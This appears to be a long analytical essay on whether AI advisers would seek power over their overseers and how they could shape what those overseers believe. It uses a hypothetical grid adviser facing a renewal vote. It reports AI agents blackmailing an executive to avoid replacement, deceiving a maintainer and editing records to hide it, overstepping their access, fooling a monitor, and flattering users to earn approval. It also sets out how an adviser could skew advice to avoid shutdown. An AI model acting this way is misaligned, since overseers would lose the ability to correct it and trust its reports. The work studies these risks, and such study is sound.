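Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the defenders. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it could bring about, where each result is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every result that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept some risk to reach it. Survival nearly always expands the range in this way, since a surviving agent could usually get the results of its own death by doing nothing.

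So there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then neither position includes everything that the other offers. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle all such cases unless we know something about the agent's goals. His proof uses a pair of options, which with four possible outcomes look like this:

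| | Rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely | Raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is content with every outcome but one | 1 (certain to be content) | 5/6 |
| Agent that wants only one of the four | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out its one bad outcome, and an agent that is hard to please prefers to improve the odds of its one good outcome, but neither option simply gives the agent more power.

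The grid adviser faces a choice of this kind. If it misleads the board, it makes a shutdown less likely but loses its clean record and any permissions the board would give only to an adviser it had never caught lying. Without knowing the adviser's goal, we can't say whether misleading the board or staying honest would give it more power, so Tarsney's result doesn't predict whether it will deceive anyone.

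Convergence predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, or something close to it. Absolute power here means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with almost any goal would be better off with that power, and for many goals it would be worth taking large risks to get it. An AI that could make anyone believe anything would have nearly that much power wherever decisions depend on beliefs. The motive is therefore easiest to predict if the strongest claims about persuasive ability are true. Convergence is a much weaker guide to what the AI would do if people are hard to persuade and the AI has capable rivals.

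Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he thinks it's unclear whether they will be hard to align. But he says an even chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

An AI could have power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. But people who want different things and won't defer to one another compete for power. If the adviser and the board disagree about whether to renew, only one of them can get its way.

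### A reply that doesn't need random goals

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers Gallow by starting from the fact that people can override the AI. Whatever the AI's goal, if achieving it takes time, there is some chance that people will stop or redirect the AI first. The AI's expected loss is that chance multiplied by what it would lose. The adviser in the earlier example would succeed with probability 0.9 if left alone, so a 40% chance of shutdown gives it an expected loss of 0.36. It could reduce this loss by obeying, making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers or removing them, and it would choose among these options by how much it would have to give up for each.

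According to Clark, even an AI that truly aims at human welfare can face this problem. Its goal rules out destroying humanity but still allows it to mislead the few people who can switch it off. If the grid serves fifty million people, the harm of misleading five board members barely reduces total welfare, and the AI adviser may believe that its continued operation benefits all fifty million. Clark allows for theories of welfare on which living under unaccountable power harms everyone subject to it. An AI that accepted such a theory would count that harm for all fifty million people and might not mislead the board.

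Clark's argument works only if the AI sees human intervention purely as a loss. If the adviser expects the board to catch some of its mistakes, or suspects that it may have the wrong goal, then oversight has benefits for it as well as drawbacks. Clark also concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of the pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The argument doesn't answer Thorstad's bank example either, since an agent can have an incentive and still care more about something else.

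### Could a superintelligence keep a bad goal?

Other critics reject the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In a forum post about their paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one of them gives their reconstruction of the premises: a superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis is true. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one already has. They suggest that a machine with general intelligence could reflect on a bad goal and give it up.

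Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine's present goal is the only standard it has for judging a new one. By that standard, changing the goal will usually look like a mistake, as in Bostrom's argument about protecting final goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes part of this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

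Objective moral truths, if they exist, might supply the missing standard. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover them, and that knowing them would have to move it to act. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but thinks the possibility should lower our estimate of the risk somewhat. If any condition fails, the grid adviser could understand why deceiving the board is wrong and remain unmoved.

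As Bostrom noted, an agent might also change its goals so that others will trust it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip-making AI whose programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise later. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes equal weight with paperclips, then makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change. This serves its original goal, because it expects to make more paperclips with the new goals than if it were turned off.

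The bargain works only if the AI cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would not need to change. Their argument is therefore more reassuring about an adviser that depends on its board than about a superintelligence that depends on nobody. The argument also requires the board to see more than the adviser's behaviour, because otherwise an adviser that only appeared trustworthy would win its vote as easily as one that was.

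### What AI systems have done

The best-known early evidence of motive came from Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025. Models from several developers played an email assistant at an invented company. The assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to expose him. The models are now outdated, but the tests are still relevant because the AI itself was at risk. They show that a model facing replacement can reason its way to pressuring a person. They are poor evidence of a lasting wish to survive, because the experimenters wrote a scenario that left the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

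In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found AI agents trying to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that seven models attempted in 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

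This was an attempt at strategic influence, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, the agent did it to complete the exercise. Testers had given it open internet access and switched off filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

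An agent might deceive people to finish a task, or to serve a standing goal that it keeps from task to task. An agent with only a task has no further use for the maintainer's trust once the exercise is over. An agent with a standing goal of staying in operation would have a reason to cultivate its overseers' trust all the time, even when its work was going well. The AISI incident counts against the idea that a capable model's moral understanding will reliably stop it from deceiving strangers. It is evidence of deception to finish a task, but not of a goal that lasted beyond the exercise.

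The difference shrinks as tasks get longer. A company that asks the grid adviser to keep blackouts low for ten years has given it a ten-year goal, and every annual vote could interrupt the work. The task would then give the adviser a reason to care what the board believes, even if training had given it no lasting goals of its own.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.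 The finding about concealment does not cover the AISI incident, which Anthropic had not yet assessed.

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and when Anthropic later showed its reasoning to an automated monitor, the monitor accepted this claim and missed the incident. In follow-up questioning, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. That would fit a system that manages what observers think of it, but its answers were inconsistent, and Anthropic doesn't conclude that it was trying to evade oversight. Its claims about a simulation could have misled the monitor even if the model wrote them only to justify carrying on.

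Models also differ considerably. In a simulated version of one of these exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to training may explain some of the improvement, which would support Thorstad's point that designers' choices matter. But it is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

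## The case that human beliefs are hard to move at scale

Many sceptics accept that AI argues well in conversation but doubt that this gives it much power over what a population thinks. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks making AI persuasive is the easy part. He expects people's limited attention and settled views to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether it is used for good or ill.

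### Getting people to listen

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Researchers mostly skip this step by paying people to talk to a chatbot, but outside experiments people can ignore it. Tadepalli describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

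Suppose a campaign texts a million people and, at that response rate, 17,000 reply. If the chatbot changes one vote in twenty among them, it gains 850 votes. Doubling either its persuasiveness or the number of replies would raise the gain to 1,700. Even a chatbot that won over everyone who replied would gain only 17,000 votes, or 1.7% of the people it texted, plus any friends they then convinced. Scarce attention therefore limits an AI's influence, though a gain of that size could still decide a close election.

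Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing to generate, so most of the money spent on AI persuasion presumably goes on reaching people.

People also choose whom they listen to. Tadepalli points out that participants in experiments treat the AI as a trusted source by default, while a canvasser has to get the voter's attention before the voter shuts the door. He also thinks people who volunteer for these conversations probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This second point is less convincing, because the pay gives them another reason to take part.

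In an election, each side answers the other's arguments and can use the same chatbots. If both sides persuade equally well, their efforts largely cancel out, however skilled they are.

These obstacles protect the public from persuasion by strangers much more than they protect overseers from persuasion by an adviser. The grid adviser already has the board's attention, because reading its reports is part of the board's job. It has also earned some trust, and when it speaks privately to a board member, no one else challenges its claims unless the board has hired someone to do so.

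### Changing a view that someone already holds

A voter who has argued about immigration for twenty years has already heard most of what a chatbot could say about it. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a large British experiment whose researchers expect psychological limits on how far people will change their views. They also say that AI persuades best in long conversations full of information, which may be among the hardest conditions to create in ordinary life.

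People are also less gullible than is widely assumed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, cite research showing that strong arguments move people more than weak ones, and suggest that this may partly explain why mass persuasion is difficult. But in their own experiments, chatbots that were allowed to lie raised people's belief in conspiracy theories substantially. People may be good at recognising a weak argument and still have no way of knowing that a strong one rests on invented facts. The participants had been unsure about the theories beforehand, though, so we can't infer much from the experiments about settled views.

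People may resist an AI less than they would resist a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all participants exchanged messages with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind, which would make arguing with it pointless. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in its code.

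One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Few people have much at stake in that question, so the effect might be weaker for abortion or immigration. The board's situation is closer to the exercise example, because its members have no long-held views about whether the adviser's software tests were too easy, and the question isn't tied to their political loyalties.

### Whether intelligence removes these limits

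A voter who deletes a text message unread will not be persuaded by it, however good it is. In a 2025 experiment described by Bocconi University, 24 language models, from very small ones to GPT-4, wrote messages of about 200 words on American policy issues. Model size alone did little to make the messages more persuasive. But those models are now old, and a 200-word message leaves little room for skill.

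Simon describes a much larger study of conversations, in which bigger models did persuade better. Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than size, as did telling it to pack its answers with facts. Tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics did not help much. This is some evidence that an AI would not gain a large advantage by modelling each listener, although the grid adviser could learn much more than that about a board member over several years.

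In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that human limitations are as severe in relatively few real-world tasks as they are in chess, where fast calculation matters and AI far outperforms humans. Other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance affects the result in ways no amount of skill can remove. They believe humans are already close to the limit in two such tasks, forecasting political events and persuasion.

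### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This is narrower than predicting that AI will never be superhuman at persuasion, because it covers only actions that harm the person's own interests, not beliefs. The humans in the comparison may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction is not fully precise, because they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

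Experiments on political attitudes can't refute the prediction, because participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection to an earlier set of tests. Some of those tests let people give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate to charity anyway. The same objection applies to the experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more money than professional canvassers. Linch adds that those donations were only fractions of a pound. The prediction also doesn't cover the honest persuader that Binder describes, which looks for actions that benefit both sides.

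It's less clear whether the prediction covers people who are misled about their own interests. Board members who renew a dangerous adviser because of a slanted report think they are protecting the grid. If this counts as acting against their own interest, the adviser only needs to control what they know, without overcoming their self-interest. A human lobbyist who writes none of the board's reports is probably far below the limit of what is possible. If it doesn't count, the prediction doesn't apply to the adviser.

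Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will hold back its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Scarce attention could similarly limit persuasion. This argument could hold even if the 2025 prediction failed, because a superhuman persuader would still need people to listen.

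However, Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent. For instance, they want to find out whether drug testing can be made faster. People could also remove the attention bottleneck without meaning to, by involving AI advisers in more and more decisions.

### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, we should be able to see it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Tadepalli would expect a late swing toward Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

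This is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns advertisements made with AI, whereas the experiments that worry people mostly involve conversations. There was also no control group to show how far off the polls would have been without the advertisements. If the advertisements had won Republicans one point, the polls might otherwise have been wrong by five.

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is more direct. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, so none drew much engagement from real people. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to get attention, as Simon would expect. But OpenAI could report only on operations it had caught, and the most successful ones may also be the hardest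 to catch.

Tadepalli limits his claim to direct messages about politics and on social media. The claim does not cover other kinds of influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends or an AI adviser that writes its overseers' reports.

### Between the laboratory and the world

Linch takes a position between the sceptics and those who think AI persuasion is already superhuman. In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI ranked somewhere between the median human and the median professional in persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and leading mass movements as well as winning arguments. In December, Linch kept that estimate for the real world but estimated that in the laboratory AI ranked between professionals and the best humans.

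Linch bases the real-world estimate on how little seems to have changed. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for white-collar work, while software engineers have adopted them much faster. If AI could already do much of a salesperson's job at a professional level, we would expect sales firms to adopt it as quickly as software firms. Linch gives this general impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

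However, laboratory tests that rule out lying may underestimate what a dishonest AI could do. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the model reached the 98th percentile of real users. The accounts lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. Still, people post on this forum because they want to hear opposing arguments, so the AI did not have to compete for their attention as it usually would.

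### Replies to the sceptics, and which of them can be tested

One reply is that influence might succeed without being noticed. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and hearing that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Remarks like this across millions of conversations would not look like a propaganda campaign, and any effect on an election would be hard to separate from other influences on voters.

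This reply could be used to explain away any lack of evidence, so it needs its own test. Researchers can randomly give some people a chatbot that quietly favours one side and others a neutral one, then compare their opinions after several weeks. Trials of this kind have begun. They can measure how much a particular method of steering changes opinions, but not whether anyone is already using it on the public.

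Another reply is that an AI may need to persuade only a few well-placed people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Such a group has to convince only a few people in charge of hiring, and its success wouldn't show up in an opinion poll. The AI agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code needed to persuade only him, although he refused. AISI cautions that examples like these don't show how effective such influence is.

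Researchers could test this by giving auditors or code reviewers a realistic exercise in which an AI secretly tries to get something past them, and comparing the AI with skilled humans who try the same thing. An exercise of a few days would still miss the effect of a years-long relationship.

Finally, the sceptics' evidence comes from today's systems, which may be far less capable than a superintelligence. Experiments on current models can't rule out that later ones will far surpass the best human persuaders. But researchers can check whether each new generation gets more people to reply, keeps them talking longer and changes more settled views. If new models argue better but people ignore them as often as before, that would support the view that the audience limits persuasion. If new models also get better at winning attention, then attention is less of a barrier than the sceptics believe.

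## The case that influence needs no strategy

An AI might determine what people believe without trying to. If the grid adviser's reports are too reassuring, the board keeps a dangerous system running, whether the adviser wrote them to win votes or picked up the habit in training. On this view, the dispute between writers who expect a scheming superintelligence and critics who doubt its motive matters less than it seems, because both assume an AI would have to attempt influence. Two ordinary processes could produce the same result without a strategy. Developers train models on human approval, which rewards flattery as well as good work, and people who work with a helpful adviser tend to adopt its leanings.

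### How training on approval teaches flattery

Chatbot developers commonly train their models partly on human ratings. The model writes several answers to a question, and people score them, or a second model predicts how people would score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The scores don't show why a rater liked an answer. Being right is the best way to score well when raters can check the facts, but when they can't, an answer that only looks right scores just as well, and a flattering one may score better.

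Suppose the company that built the grid adviser retrains it every month on the board's ratings. The board members, who can't inspect the software, approve of nine in ten reassuring reports but only six in ten worrying ones. Training would then push the adviser towards reassurance whether or not the grid was safe. After a year, its reports could look the same as those of an adviser trying to win renewal, even if it had no information about the renewal vote.

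Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled everyday chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

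This targeting doesn't require a plan. A model that manipulated nobody would miss the extra approval available from the vulnerable 2% of users, and a model that manipulated everyone would lose approval from the rest. Training therefore favours a model that can tell the two groups apart. Targeting also makes the habit hard to catch, because an inspector who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable ones. A learned habit can escape notice almost as well as a deliberate plan, though it won't adapt to the inspector's methods unless further training changes it.

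Williams and Carroll used simulated users and feedback that could be gamed, so their experiment shows what training can teach a model, but not how often models in real products learn it. A commercial case followed in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users excessively. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

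Models have continued to flatter users since that update. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that tested five models using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The models often agreed more with users when given information about them, and for three of the five, a condensed user profile produced the largest increase. One model showed no significant change, so knowing the user does not inevitably lead to flattery. In other studies, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict liked the assistant more and were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. If people prefer an assistant that flatters them, training on their preferences will tend to produce more flattery.

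Encouragement can also crowd out disagreement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines an AI agent meant to help people reflect on their choices. After participants took a position, the agent affirmed their view 42 times more often than it challenged it. Over four sessions, the agent never challenged 55% of participants. These studies measure how models behave but don't isolate the cause, so we can't tell from them how much of the flattery comes from training on approval.

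Flattery mostly strengthens beliefs people already hold. If one board member favours gas and another favours batteries, a flattering adviser will make each more confident and move their views further apart. A lean instead draws people with different views, or no view yet, towards the same answer.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) observes that when experts hand work to an AI agent, people usually assume the experts still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic published a test of that assumption in October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a fictional cooperative's advice programme for farmers. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand the programme or end it, and would expand it only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%.

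The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a virtual coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favour, and another determined which way it would lean on the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side, but to stay honest, never falsify data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

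Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the options, and a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each decision:

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
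| How to compare farms | Track changes before and after enrolment, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that enrolled, or all members | 81% |

Overall, the analysts followed the lean 86% of the time. They would have matched a coin flip half the time even if the agent had no influence, so the lean didn't cause all of these choices. Suppose the lean determined some share of the choices and half of the rest matched it by chance. That share is then 72%, because 72 plus half of the remaining 28 is 86. Herdağdelen and colleagues also estimate the effect at 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

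KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated a position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal tends to pull later judgments towards it.

But the agent also changed the minds of analysts who already had a preference. In the 38 cases where an analyst expressed one before the agent gave its view, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. 凤凰网 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against two of the plan's main choices, and the analyst told it to use its own recommendation.

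### Whose reasons were they?

Afterwards, the analysts explained each decision without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None had suspected that the agent had been assigned its views. Analysts who followed the agent's lean every time were about as confident in their recommendation as those who resisted at least once (71 versus 73 out of 100).

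The 15% figure doesn't mean the others were hiding anything. The questionnaire asked why they chose one option over the other, and they could answer with a good argument wherever it came from. The results also don't show how many analysts were persuaded, since some may have thought both options were fine and gone along to save time. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave this open. It would make little difference to the cooperative's board, which would receive the same report either way.

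People failed to notice this kind of influence long before they worked with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

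### The final recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant. If the lean had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent led analysts to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate of the programme's benefit. That effect was 23 points and also not significant.

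By the time the analysts reached the recommendation, they had little left to decide, because their estimate was either above the board's threshold or below it. Each of the four earlier decisions could move that estimate by several percentage points. The agent's leans on those four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, not committed to in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It does suggest how an adviser could shape a conclusion without arguing for it. The grid adviser, for example, might influence the renewal vote by suggesting how to count a blackout, without mentioning renewal.

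### Why people would keep such an adviser

The analysts had good reason to rely on the agent. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), those who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for a group without AI. Serious flaws in method or code affected 3 of the 50 analyses made with the agent and 6 of the 11 made without it. The comparison is rough because the group without AI was small and had chosen to work that way, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a board that banned the agent to avoid its biases might get worse analyses.

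The law professor Thomas Smith considers this problem in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). If a machine's advice is reliably better than a person's own judgment, deferring to it is often rational. But a career of deference may erode the abilities the person needs to control the machine. Institutions make this worse when they require a justification only from people who depart from the recommendation. A grid board member who had to write a memo every time she disagreed with the adviser, but not when she agreed, would probably disagree less often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents also makes oversight difficult, while long use weakens the skills that oversight requires.

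Expertise may offer some protection, but the evidence is mixed. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, neither experience, education nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who worked on a data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less. The two results are compatible, because careful checking can expose an error but can't settle a choice between two defensible methods.

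People sometimes give AI advice too little weight. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information. But radiologists reading scans are doing a familiar task and have formed their own views. The analysts knew their methods but were new to farming, and the agent did much of the work. A board that relies on the grid adviser for its information is probably more like the analysts.

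### How far the experiment reaches

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which stops them from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, but they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the main result, which is large and uses the obvious measure, but it is a better reason for caution about smaller effects. The study also used a single task with synthetic data, and almost a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience.

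The researchers told the agent to argue for a side, which matters most for the claim that influence needs no strategy. The experiment therefore shows that people adopt a lean when an agent argues for it. An agent without such instructions might mention its preference less often or less forcefully, but it would still have preferences. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Nobody has yet measured how much an agent's natural leans influence analysts.

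### When many people consult the same model

Random leans would largely cancel out across many users, but a model's natural lean points the same way for everyone. Suppose the grid board asks five consultants whether gas or batteries would be cheaper over twenty years. The board starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, and each consultant is right 70% of the time. If all five recommend gas, how confident should the board be? That depends on how they reached their answers:

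| How the consultants reach their answers | Credence in gas after all five recommend it |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 0.99 |
| Each follows a shared AI model 72% of the time and otherwise judges independently | 0.82 |
| Each repeats the shared model's answer | 0.70 |

The model in this example is also right 70% of the time. In the bottom row, the board has heard one opinion five times. If it believes the consultants worked independently, it will be almost certain when it should have considerable doubt. The consultants may also believe they worked independently, since most of the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study didn't mention the agent when they explained their choices. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made a related mistake by not accounting for the overlap between the AI's predictions and their own information.

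凤凰网 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a "false consensus" if many teams use one model, and that it could make reviews of AI safety less independent. An outside auditor who analysed the grid adviser's test results with the adviser's own model might confirm the adviser's conclusions just because the two shared a bias.

Many researchers may already use the same model. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 surveyed social scientists regularly used a coding agent, and 86% of those users worked with Claude Code. The true share is probably lower, because the survey recruited people by offering access to Claude accounts.

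A shared lean can also benefit the company that made the model, even if nobody planned it. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents could choose between software kits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. Codex mostly switched when told that the rival's kit was better, so evidence can change at least some leans.

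However, agents running on the same model can still reach different answers. *150 Claude Agents Same Data Different Results*, by Ciprian, describes an experiment in which Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same data, hypotheses and instructions. The agents reached substantially different results because they made different reasonable choices about method. The amount of false consensus a model creates will therefore vary from question to question.

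### What a goal would add

People who expect strategic influence can accept all of this and reply that an agent with a goal could use the same channel. A coin flip set the lean in the analysts' case, but an agent's aims could set it just as easily. The agent didn't need to lie, and none of the 50 analysts suspected anything. By the earlier calculation, an adviser with a 5% risk of discovery would gain by misleading a board that had even a 15% chance of shutting it down once well informed. A board that knew what to look for would probably be harder to fool than analysts who had no reason to be suspicious.

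Advisers that aim to harm users can also influence them through this channel. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers made people up to 38 percentage points more likely to prefer a worse option in financial decisions, and up to 20 points more likely in emotional ones. Most participants still called them helpful. As in the analysts' experiment, the researchers set the advisers' aim.

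A goal would also change which topics the influence affected. An ordinary bias comes from training and may affect advice on crop yields as much as advice on safety tests, regardless of the stakes. An adviser with the goal of staying in operation could be neutral on a hundred questions and biased only on the three that determined whether it passed its tests. Anyone who checked a random sample of its advice would find little wrong with it.

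If the adviser's bias is accidental, the board might reduce it by asking for the best case on each side. A strategic adviser could agree to this and then argue one side slightly less well than it could.

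## What a strategic adviser can make a rational listener believe

An adviser that argues one side slightly less well than it could is relying on the board not to allow for this. Economists have studied what happens when the listener does allow for it. In their basic model, the listener knows what the adviser wants and how it chooses its evidence, and she draws the right conclusion from that evidence. The adviser can still gain, but only within limits that don't depend on how clever it is.

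### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a credence in guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what he chose, and he is legally required to report the full result.

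Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that always flags the guilty and flags each innocent defendant with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 guilty ones and, on average, 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

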